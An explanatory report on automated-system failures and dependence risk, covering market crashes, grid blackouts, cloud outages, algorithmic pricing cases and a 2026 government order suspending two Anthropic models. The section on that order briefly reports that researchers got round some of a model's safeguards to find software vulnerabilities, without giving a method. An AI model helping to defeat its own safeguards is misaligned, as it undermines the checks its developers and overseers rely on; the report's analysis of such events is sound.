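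The rest of the market kept working. Investors rescued Knight within days, and the company said the range of rescuers showed its "critical role in the capital markets" (IBTimes UK, *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch*, 2013). A rival, GETCO, merged with Knight the year after the rescue. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

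Knight bore most of the loss itself, so it had a strong commercial reason to prevent the fault. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote real prices the following Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A firm's interest in avoiding losses is therefore a weaker safeguard when the firm treats each failure as a separate problem.

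### Bonds, sterling and cryptocurrency

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded, between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning. This was a very large move for one of the most heavily traded markets in the world. Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news at 9:33 could explain the move. Five American agencies examined the trading records and reported in July 2015 that they had found no single cause. Banks had widened the gap between the prices at which they would buy and sell. Fast trading firms had kept their gap narrow but offered to trade smaller amounts. Both kinds of firm were sensibly limiting their own risk, but together they made it possible for even modest orders to move prices.

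Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and regained most of the loss within about ten minutes. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements found several causes. Few people trade sterling at that hour, and the staff on duty tended to be less experienced. Some firms had to sell as the price fell to hedge options, much as portfolio insurers had in 1987. The committee also thought a pause in sterling futures trading in Chicago may have worsened the fall. Firms whose systems used the futures price as a reference stopped trading the currency itself, although the currency market stayed open. A pause in one market may therefore leave a connected market with fewer buyers.

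Borrowing drove the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025. Prices began to fall after President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Someone who buys $10,000 of Bitcoin with $1,000 of her own money loses all of it if the price falls by 10%, so cryptocurrency exchanges automatically sell a borrower's holdings shortly before that point. These forced sales can set off more, as they can with indebted hedge funds. CoinGlass, a data company, counted about $19 billion of forced closures of traders' positions in 24 hours, affecting more than 1.6 million traders. The total is uncertain because some exchanges do not publish every closure.

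Some platforms also closed profitable positions when the losing side could not pay. A trader who had bet on one currency falling to protect herself against losses on another could lose that protection during the crash. Careful risk management might not have prevented this, because the platform's program closed positions without traders' consent.

### Time to react and lasting damage

| Episode | Trigger | Amplifier | Time for people to act | What ended it | Lasting damage |
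|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 1987 | Trade figures and a tax proposal | Portfolio insurance and sales in anticipation of it | Several days | Federal Reserve support, probably | Prices took about two years to recover |
| US shares, 2010 | A large sale in a nervous market | Sales tied to volume, loss of buyers | 13 minutes | Probably the five-second pause | Small, apart from trades at very low prices |
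| Knight, 2012 | Old code on one server | No automatic limit, a mistaken repair | 45 minutes, after 90 minutes of e-mails | Knight stopped the orders | Knight lost its independence |
| US bonds, 2014 | Unclear | Smaller offers to trade | 12 minutes | Prices reversed without intervention | None obvious |
| Sterling, 2016 | Unclear | Few traders, hedging, a futures pause | Minutes | Buyers returned | Small |
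| Cryptocurrency, 2025 | A tariff threat | Forced sales by borrowers | Minutes to hours | Forced sales subsided and buyers returned | Permanent losses for many borrowers |

The shortest crashes did little lasting damage to the market as a whole. Prices rebounded because investors had not changed their minds about what the assets were worth. In 1987 many investors had changed their minds, and people could not prevent a much larger loss even though they had days to act. Speed mattered for a different reason in 2012, when every minute Knight took on new obligations that it could not cancel just because it had made a mistake.

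A rebound also does not help someone who has already sold. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so a customer whose stop-loss order sold her shares at 59% below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss. The borrowers of October 2025 were in a similar position, because a later rise in Bitcoin could not restore holdings that an exchange had already sold. Market prices measured an hour or a day later do not reflect these losses.

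### No official case of an AI agent crash

No official inquiry appears to have attributed a market disruption in 2026 to AI agents. This fits the surveys and Michael Barr's remarks, which suggest that few firms yet let AI agents trade on their own.

The absence of a finding is only modestly reassuring, partly because investigations take time. The report on the flash crash took about five months, the report on the bond market took about nine, and Sarao's role became public after nearly five years. Trading records show who placed an order and when, but usually not what kind of program chose it. Even with account-level data, Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer from trading behavior which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders. To learn whether a language model had made a decision, investigators would need records from the firm that ran it.

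### Ordinary days

Studying only crashes creates a selection problem. If programs place 80% of orders every trading day, they will place about 80% on the day of a crash, even if they do nothing to cause it. To show that automation makes crashes more likely, researchers have to compare markets or periods with different levels of automation, including those without crashes.

Crash rates with and without automation are hard to compare because crashes are rare. Suppose a market averages one crash per decade without automation and two with it. If crashes arrive independently, the market has a 26% chance of at least two crashes in a given decade without automation, and a 41% chance of at most one with it. A decade of data could easily lead to the wrong conclusion, and over several decades the technology and the rules also change.

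Researchers can measure the cost of trading on ordinary days much more reliably. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) did so by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003, the exchange replaced clerks' manual entry of the best available prices with software that published every change immediately, which made trading by algorithm easier. Because the exchange introduced the software for different shares at different times, the researchers could compare shares that already had it with shares that did not.

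"Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?" (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies and made quoted prices more informative. The effects for small companies were unclear. Even a saving of a tenth of a cent per share, on 8 billion shares a day, would save investors about $2 billion a year. But the study covered a period of generally rising prices, and it left open whether algorithms help as much when markets are turbulent or falling.

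The later study *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) partly fills that gap by examining many sudden price jumps rather than a few famous crashes, which reduces the selection problem. On average, high-frequency traders bought when others were selling heavily and sold when others were buying. They did this when one share moved sharply on its own, but when several shares moved at once, they took more liquidity from the market than they supplied. They were therefore least helpful in shared shocks, such as the crises Danielsson fears, although their programs were much simpler than the AI systems he has in mind.

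## Case reports: power grids, cloud services and AI suppliers

Software has divided work among power plants for more than half a century, and on almost every day people outside the industry had no reason to think about it. Power grids therefore provide a long record of automated coordination on ordinary days, which reports on market crashes lack. That record is a useful baseline for judging failures of shared software and the events of June 2026, when a government order cut customers off from two AI models that were working normally.

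### Electricity dispatch

Large American grid operators run an optimisation program about every five minutes. In a simplified version, plant *i* generates *g*ᵢ megawatts at a cost of *c*ᵢ per megawatt-hour, and the program picks the outputs that minimise

*c*₁*g*₁ + *c*₂*g*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*g*ₙ

Total output must equal demand, and no plant or power line may exceed its limit. The price in each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there.

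In the earlier example, 300 megawatts of wind at £5, 400 of nuclear at £20 and 200 from a 500-megawatt gas plant at £80 met a demand of 900, so the price was £80. If the line from the wind farm to the city can carry only 200 megawatts, the program cuts wind to 200 and raises gas to 300, which costs an extra £7,500 an hour. An extra megawatt would cost £80 in the city but only £5 next to the wind farm, which has power it cannot send out. A company planning a factory that uses a lot of electricity then has a good reason to build it near the wind farm.

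The cheapest plan is not safe enough by itself, because a large plant can stop without warning. If the nuclear plant in this example fails, the other two can produce at most 800 of the 900 megawatts needed. The operator therefore pays in advance for at least another 100 megawatts, perhaps from batteries or from factories willing to switch off. Plants also adjust their output automatically within seconds when supply and demand differ. Control room staff can overrule the program, order plants to start and, as a last resort, cut off customers.

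Carlson, Chen and colleagues estimated in *MISO Unlocks Billions in Savings* (2012) that better optimisation and a shared market saved the American Midwest between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 to 2010. Several of them worked for the grid operator, MISO, so the estimate is not independent. Part of the saving also came from pooling many companies' plants.

Reserves can also be too small to cover a failure. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line, and a gas plant and an offshore wind farm lost output at almost the same time. The operator held about 1,000 megawatts of reserve, but the loss soon passed 1,300. Automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to protect supply to everyone else. Those customers had power again within 45 minutes, but many rail passengers waited much longer because one family of trains had shut down when the grid's frequency dropped,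 and drivers could not restart some of them until a technician arrived.

Electricity dispatch has advantages that few other automated systems share. The program follows fixed rules to pursue an easily stated goal, one operator can see every large plant, and a mismatch between supply and demand changes the grid's frequency almost immediately.

### 14 August 2003: a control room without alarms

Staff can use their authority only if they know what is happening. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, did not realise for almost an hour and a half that their alarm software had stopped. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), by a joint task force of the two governments, reconstructs the day.

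| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's program for estimating the state of the grid starts to give bad results. An analyst corrects it but forgets to switch its automatic runs back on |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 2:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 | The backup fails |
| 3:05–3:41 | Three major power lines sag into overgrown trees and disconnect |
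| 3:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells technicians that nothing is updating |
| 4:04 | MISO's program is fully working again |
| 4:06 | Another major line disconnects, and the failure begins to spread across the region |
| 4:13 | The spread is essentially over |

FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms to tell them when a line failed, so a stalled alarm system looked the same to them as an afternoon with no line failures. The backup server did not help because it took over the alarm program in its stalled state. Technicians received automatic messages about the servers and restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m., but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked.

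Neighbouring companies and others telephoned FirstEnergy's operators to report problems, but the calls conflicted with a display that showed nothing wrong. The operators kept trusting the display, which had stopped giving warnings. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, received warnings but did not read them.

The task force judged that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to make this cut. They also had an hour between the first of the three line failures and the start of the cascade, but for more than half of it they didn't know that their alarms had failed.

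After 4:06, people could do almost nothing. Protective devices disconnect a line or a plant when they detect conditions that could damage it. Each disconnection pushed power onto other lines and triggered more devices there, and more than 500 generating units shut down within minutes. The same devices probably saved a great deal of equipment. Most customers had power again within a day or two, though some in the United States waited four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

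Better software alone would not have kept the lines out of the trees, and the task force also blamed poor tree trimming and FirstEnergy's weak understanding of its own network. But because the alarm system failed, people lost the time they had to contain an ordinary fault.

### 19 July 2024: the CrowdStrike update

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed in one control room, but the security company CrowdStrike sent a single fault to computers all over the world within 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's program Falcon watches for attacks from deep inside the Windows operating system, so an error in Falcon can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack.

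*External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024) traced the failure to files that could refer to 21 pieces of information when Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon did not need to read it, and CrowdStrike's tests had not exposed the mismatch. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value for the 21st. Falcon tried to read it from a part of memory that did not contain it, and Windows crashed.

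CrowdStrike released the file at 4:09 a.m. Greenwich time and withdrew it at 5:27. Many customers had chosen to receive new versions of Falcon late, so that others would find the faults first. This did not protect them, because the delay applied only to the program itself, and CrowdStrike sent the small files to everyone at once.

Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, since many could not stay on long enough to receive a correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often after finding a long recovery key for an encrypted disk. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing them all would take about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July, ten days after the crashes, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were connected to its service again.

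Those 8.5 million machines were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud failures, used a model to estimate direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines had firmer figures for its own losses. It told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, lost $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million. The same faulty file did much less damage at some rivals that also used CrowdStrike, and they recovered sooner. Delta took longer because its system for matching crews to flights had fallen far behind and needed days to catch up.

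*Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, by Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues at the Bank of England, includes the CrowdStrike failure among recent incidents. It distinguishes weaknesses of individual firms from those of the whole financial system, such as reliance on shared technology. But the threat to financial stability comes from losing services that the economy cannot do without, such as payments, lending and insurance. A supplier could therefore have thousands of banks as customers and still pose little danger to the system if none of them needed it to provide those services.

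### 19–20 October 2025: Amazon's missing addresses

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Its failure in October 2025 began in software that manages addresses. Programs find each other on the internet by looking up a name and receiving a numerical address, and AWS changes the addresses of its large services constantly to spread the work over many machines. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) explains how this automation left DynamoDB, a database on which many other services rely, with no address at all in northern Virginia:

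1. A planning program regularly produces a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program work independently to put the lists into use.
2. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
3. Meanwhile, another copy put a much newer list into use and began deleting old ones.
4. The slow copy finally put its own list into use. Its earlier check no longer applied, so it replaced a newer list with an older one.
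5. The other copy then deleted that list because of its age, which removed every address for the database.

AWS ran several copies of the software so that the service would continue if one failed, but the fault arose from two copies working at the same time. The fault left the records in a state the software could not repair, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand.

They did so in just under three hours, but full recovery took about 14. AWS uses another program to track the physical machines that run its customers' programs. Once the database returned, this program tried to reconnect to a huge number of machines at once. Many attempts timed out before it could finish them and rejoined the queue. Engineers had to slow the flow of new work and restart parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks began removing working machines from service because their network settings had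 not yet arrived, so engineers turned off the automatic removal. AWS also disabled the faulty address automation worldwide until it could correct the problem.

The outage interrupted shops, games, messaging services and some British banks. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* puts the potential losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. CyberCube, which models insurance losses, estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million, which gives little more than a rough order of magnitude. Lost sales also overstate the harm when customers only delay their purchases.

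### The cloud outages of autumn 2026

Exactly a year later, a Google data centre in London lost power. The site had two electricity feeds, A and B, and diesel generators that should have started if both failed. A generator test on 14 October had revealed a problem, so staff disconnected feed B for repairs. At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, an underground cable fault outside the site cut feed A.

The batteries could supply power for about five minutes while the generators started, but the generators never received the signal to start, according to Google Cloud (2026). The sensor for feed B was on the far side of the open switch, where the line was still live, so the controller detected a healthy supply that could not reach the building. The backup controller ran identical logic and used the same sensors, so it produced the same error. The false reading also blocked staff from using the controller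 to move the site to a standby feed. They switched feeds another way, but only after the batteries had run out.

Standby power arrived about an hour after the failure, but most services took until 1:08 p.m. to return, six hours and eight minutes after customers first lost them, because engineers first had to check the storage devices that had stopped abruptly.

Google divides its London region into three zones so that customers' systems can keep running if one fails. When one did fail, many systems moved automatically to the other two, which did not have enough free capacity for all of them. As a result, some customers who had paid for protection across several zones still had trouble. If three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two have to run at 90% to carry the full load. If they start at 70%, they need 105%. One database service also took up to 95 minutes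 to begin switching some customers over, because notice of the failure arrived late.

Google has since corrected the controllers and told staff at the site to rehearse the manual emergency procedure twice every shift. Bainbridge had proposed regular manual practice for industrial operators more than 40 years earlier.

CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) counts 38 affected Google services and reports trouble at Lloyds and Revolut, a financial app whose card payments and transfers failed for customers across Europe. It also describes the Microsoft outage of 12–13 November, which lasted about 24 hours and reached 74 countries and territories. The outage resulted from a combination of a hidden Windows defect, a surge of traffic as Microsoft's Teams software switched over, and a lack of spare capacity at network gateways. Canadian hospitals and governments lost email, and a British union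 reported a serious effect on the health service. The Indian airline IndiGo kept flying but had trouble answering customers' emails.

A nationwide halt to American flights and a slowdown in payments at JPMorgan Chase followed within days. CityNews doubts that the incidents had a common cause, and the reported causes were different. Clusters also happen by chance. If large outages occur independently about once a month, the chance of four or more in any particular four-week period is 1.5%, but the chance of that happening in at least one of a year's 13 such periods is about 17%.

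The Bank of England took the Microsoft and Google outages as evidence that financial institutions should not rely on one provider of critical software, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that shared dependencies can make a disruption worse. During the Google outage, a bank with a second cloud provider would have avoided the overloaded zones in London, but only if that provider had reserved capacity for it. If every bank moved to the same second provider at once, they could overload that one too.

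### June 2026: two AI models withdrawn

Each of these cases involved a technical failure, but on 12 June 2026, customers of Anthropic, an American AI company, lost access to two models that were working as intended. The case therefore distinguishes the risk of dependence from the risk of technical failure more clearly than any outage can.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's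 foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic complied but disputed the need for the order. In its tests, several less capable models, including a rival's, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

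| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| 26 June | Still suspended | US government approves access for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Anthropic reports access restored |
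| 1 October | Available | According to Lagarde, still limited to organisations vetted by the US government |

Fable 5 was thus unavailable for about 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also reported its worldwide return. The length of the Mythos 5 cut-off depends on the customer. Some American organisations could have the model back after two weeks, while a European partner without US approval would have been waiting for 111 days by 1 October. Most European organisations had never had access to Mythos 5, so for them the main change was that the US government now had a say in who could use it.

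Customers who had bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too, since all three were reselling one company's model. Anthropic gave no figures in either statement on how its customers coped. Its other models stayed available, so the simplest response was to go back to one of those. Anthropic tested rival models to show that the order was unnecessary, and the results suggest that customers had substitutes for at least some security work. However, the tests covered only a few simple vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had an interest in the result.

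Christine Lagarde discussed the episode in *Where AI risks meet* (European Central Bank, 2026), a speech to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system. Bentzien's *EZB/Lagarde* (2026) reports her conclusion that the cut-off had not noticeably disrupted the financial system. Lagarde said that if nearly every institution depended on a few models to adjust its trading or find weaknesses in its own systems, losing access could threaten financial stability. She did not want Europe's access to depend on a switch that someone operates elsewhere.

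The lack of disruption is weak evidence that banks could manage without AI models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for any bank to have rebuilt its work around the model or for staff to have forgotten how to do that work. The order also did not apply to older models. A tougher test would be the sudden loss of every model from one supplier, two or three years after a bank had adopted them.

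Even then, how long a bank needs to replace a model depends on what it uses the model for. Suppose a bank's software uses an AI model to summarise loan applications. An engineer might redirect the software to another model in ten minutes, but if the bank's rules require six weeks of testing before a new model can influence lending decisions, a 19-day cut-off would end before the replacement was ready. Testing a second model in advance would remove most of that delay, though the bank would have to repeat the tests whenever either supplier changed its model.

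A second American supplier might not help against a government order. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to vetted partners. A European bank with contracts at both companies would still depend on suppliers subject to the same government. The choice of hardware is also narrow. According to Stan (2026), in *Lagarde*, the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe hosts 5%.

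Lagarde's remedy was for Europe to develop its own AI. This would protect European banks from a foreign order. But if most of them rented the same European model, they would still share its faults. A bank could also run an openly published model on its own machines. No supplier could withdraw that copy, but it may be less capable than the best rented model, and the bank would have to maintain it.

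The next order might cut off customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If Anthropic had had such checks in June, American customers could have kept both models while everyone else lost them. Governments might find it easier to issue an order that affects only the intended customers.

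### Concentration, substitution and fallback

| Case | What many users shared | How long it was unavailable | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | One company's alarm software, on a grid that served a whole region | Nearly two hours before the blackout spread | A backup server that took over the fault |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security software on under 1% of Windows computers | Hours to days, depending on repairs | Manual work, where staff could still do it |
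| AWS, 2025 | A database in one region | 3 hours for the database, about 14 for full recovery | Other regions, for customers who had prepared to use them |
| Google, 2026 | One zone of three in London | About 6 hours | Neighbouring zones without enough free capacity |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Email and office software | About 24 hours | Varied by organisation |
| Fable 5, 2026 | One supplier's newest model | About 19 days | Older models from the same supplier, immediately |

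The Fable 5 interruption was the longest in the table but did the least visible damage. Customers could switch to another model the same day, while FirstEnergy's operators took almost an hour and a half to discover that they had no working alarms.

A supplier is a single point of failure for a task if replacing it takes longer than the task can wait, whatever the supplier's market share. Suppose a company supplies rota software to 80% of a country's shops. If the software fails, managers can use last week's rota for several days, which is enough time to write a new one by hand, so the company is not a single point of failure. Suppose another company processes card payments for 5% of shops. Those shops need a day to install a rival's terminals, but customers in a queue will not wait ten minutes, so the company is a single point of failure for each shop that takes no cash.

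Market share cannot identify single points of failure, which limits what the survey figures on cloud and AI suppliers can show. CrowdStrike would have looked like a minor supplier based on its share of all Windows computers. FirstEnergy's alarm software would not have appeared in any national ranking of suppliers, because its importance came from its place in the electricity grid.

A supplier's market share affects how much harm its failure does and how easily others can fill the gap. If a supplier with share *s* of a market fails and all its customers move to its rivals, the rivals have to expand by *s*/(1 − *s*). For a supplier with 5% of the market, that is about 5%, which rivals can often absorb. For one with 40% it is 67%, and for one with 60% it is 150%. A fallback that would work for one customer can then fail because all the others need it too.

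A bank can run a drill on a quiet Sunday to measure how long it takes to switch to a second supplier. The drill will underestimate the time needed in a real outage if it uses spare capacity that a hundred other banks are also counting on.

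## Case reports and field data: automated pricing and public debt collection

A program that sets the wrong price or demands money that nobody owes can do harm for years before anyone stops it, whereas customers notice within minutes when a payment app stops working. How long the harm lasts depends a good deal on who loses money from the mistake.

### Zillow Offers: when an estimate becomes a purchase

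Since 2006, the American property website Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of what a house would sell for. In 2018 the company started Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. Owners requested offers online, and an algorithm and Zillow's pricing analysts set the price. Zillow could now lose money whenever it overestimated a house's value, while a wrong estimate on its website costs it very little.

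Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 puts the Zestimate's median error at 2.65% for houses on the market and 7.26% for others. Most people who want an instant offer haven't listed their house, so the second figure is probably the better guide, although Zillow's analysts may have improved on it. On a $400,000 house, 7.26% is about $29,000, whereas Zillow (2021) told investors on a call that it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even, or $8,000.

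Errors in pricing individual houses needn't matter to a company that buys thousands, because they would almost cancel out if they were independent. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021.

Zillow's pricing errors were correlated because it had to predict prices three to six months ahead, and a wrong prediction about the whole market makes the forecast for every house wrong in the same direction. Zillow went from a profit of 5.76% per house in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The profit was also a forecasting error, nearly as large as the loss, but a company has less reason to investigate a mistake that makes money.

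Sellers could also choose which of Zillow's mistakes to accept. Suppose 100 owners ask for an offer, and the algorithm values every house at $400,000, but half are worth $420,000 and half $380,000 because of things an algorithm can't easily detect, such as damp or a noisy neighbour. Ten owners accept: two with better houses who are in a hurry, and eight with worse ones. Those ten houses are worth $388,000 on average, so the company overpays by $12,000 per house, even though its valuations were right on average for the 100. If it lowers its offer to $388,000, the two hurried owners may refuse, leaving it with only the worse houses. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, could easily have affected Zillow, since only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to the company.

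Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found signs of adverse selection across the industry. Zillow and its rivals avoided the quarter of houses that a simple statistical model priced least accurately, and they earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-price houses they did buy. The researchers' model of the market predicts that the problem gets much worse when houses sell quickly, because an owner who can find an ordinary buyer in 30 days has little reason to accept a low instant offer unless something is wrong with the house. In a simulation of such a market, about 80% of the purchased houses that the company's valuation rated as good were actually of low quality.

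By June 2021, the typical seller found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. According to the model that Buchak and colleagues applied to Zillow, the company should have bought fewer houses, as its rivals seem to have done late that year. The researchers applied the model only after Zillow had closed its home-buying business, and they declined to speculate about why it had kept expanding.

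Investors suing Zillow blame its managers. According to a judge's summary of their claims, included in a court filing by Zillow (2026), the company started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its rivals. Managers allegedly added as much as 7% to the algorithm's offers, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut contractors' pay, so many turned down work and unrenovated houses piled up.

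If this is right, the algorithm may deserve less of the blame than it got. A 7% increase adds $28,000 to a $400,000 offer. The $304 million write-down averages about $31,000 per house Zillow bought that quarter, so increases near the top of the alleged range could explain much of it if managers applied them widely. No court has decided whether they did. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed the manual increases until after it announced the closure, which suggests that it made some but doesn't show how large they were. In *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court refused on 5 October to hear the company's objection to investors suing as a group.

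Whoever was at fault, people took the decision back from the automated system. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It could not stop at once because it had already agreed to buy more houses, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on those. The following February, however, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the houses faster and on better terms than it had projected. Although Zillow had delegated a great deal to the system, it never came to depend on it. Zillow Offers had served only a small share of the company's customers, and the Zestimate and the advertising business continued without it.

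### RealPage: one adviser for competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends a rent for each flat, and many of its customers compete with one another. Its customers gave it the rents their tenants had actually agreed to pay, which are confidential, unlike advertised rents. The Justice Department alleged that the software used this information to recommend rents to their competitors.

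Sharing this information could raise rents. In a simple example, two neighbouring buildings each have 100 flats and rent out 95 of them at $2,000 a month.

| | Other building stays at $2,000 | Other building cuts to $1,960 |
|---|---|---|
| First building stays at $2,000 | $190,000 | $184,000 |
| First building cuts to $1,960 | $192,080 | $186,200 |

The table shows the first building's monthly income, assuming that a landlord who cuts rent alone attracts three of the other's tenants. Each landlord earns more by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and tenants pay the lower rent. The landlords would earn more if both kept the higher rent, but neither can trust the other to do so, since a discount in a signed lease is hard for a competitor to see. A company that sees both sets of leases could recommend that both keep the higher rent. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing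 and Competition*, describe this worry as a wheel, with the software supplier as the hub and the firms that adopt the software as the spokes, which need not communicate with each other.

The news organisation ProPublica drew attention to RealPage in 2022. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and later added six large landlords to the suit. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the department objected to the use of confidential data, to features that limited rent decreases, and to meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. RealPage denied wrongdoing, and its lawyer said the settlement would give landlords and technology companies more certainty. The company has also argued that landlords can reject its recommendations and that the software sometimes recommends lower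 rents.

The two sides announced the settlement on 24 November 2025. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Justice Department said the deal prohibits RealPage from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents. According to *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the software may not use other landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent, but RealPage may still train its models on such data that is at least a year old. A monitor will check that the company complies. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

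The settlement needed a judge's approval, and on 1 May 2026 the government was still defending it in court against a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). In a 6 July filing, the Justice Department (2026) described the RealPage judgment as "entered", so the judge had probably approved it by then, though lawyers sometimes draft such wording in advance. Some of the landlords have settled too. A judge approved Greystar's deal with the department in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

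Because RealPage settled, no trial established how much the software had raised rents. The best estimate is probably in Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim's working paper *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They identified which buildings used pricing software and estimated how tenants respond to rents. From this they calculated what each landlord would charge if it maximised only its own profit, and if all the software's users maximised their joint profit. Actual rents fitted the joint-profit calculation better, and the difference between the two calculations was about $25 a month per flat. President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers used a related method in December 2024 and estimated about $70.

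Both figures are estimates, because nobody has observed the same flats with and without coordination. Their size depends heavily on how readily tenants would move to save money. The council also belonged to the administration that had brought the lawsuit. Calder-Wang and Kim found a benefit as well. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good times but cut them more in bad ones, which kept more flats occupied. Better pricing therefore explains some of the difference between landlords with and without the software.

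The settlement addresses the sharing of confidential information. It doesn't stop hundreds of landlords from using one supplier's formula on public data, so they could still respond to the same news in the same way.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, so researchers could study how pricing software affects competition without waiting for a lawsuit. Automated pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations' margins (the price of fuel minus its wholesale cost) before and after they adopted the software.

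The researchers first had to work out which stations had adopted pricing software, because no public record existed. A station that switches to software should, for example, start changing its prices more often and reacting faster to a nearby rival. The researchers searched each station's history for a structural break, a date after which one of these patterns shifts abruptly. They counted a station as an adopter if several of its patterns broke at about the same time. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, as one would expect if the method worked.

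A simple comparison could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software when local competition is already changing. The study therefore used adoption by each brand's headquarters as an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts but shouldn't otherwise affect its margin. If a brand introduces the software nationwide, a small-town station may get it for reasons unrelated to that town.

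The 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors gives these results:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant rise |
| Stations with local rivals | Up 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

The published version reports the same pattern. Fuel margins are thin, so a 28% rise in the margin raises the pump price by a much smaller percentage. If a station earns 8 cents a litre on petrol that sells for €1.40, a 28% increase in its margin adds about 2 cents, or 1.6% of the price.

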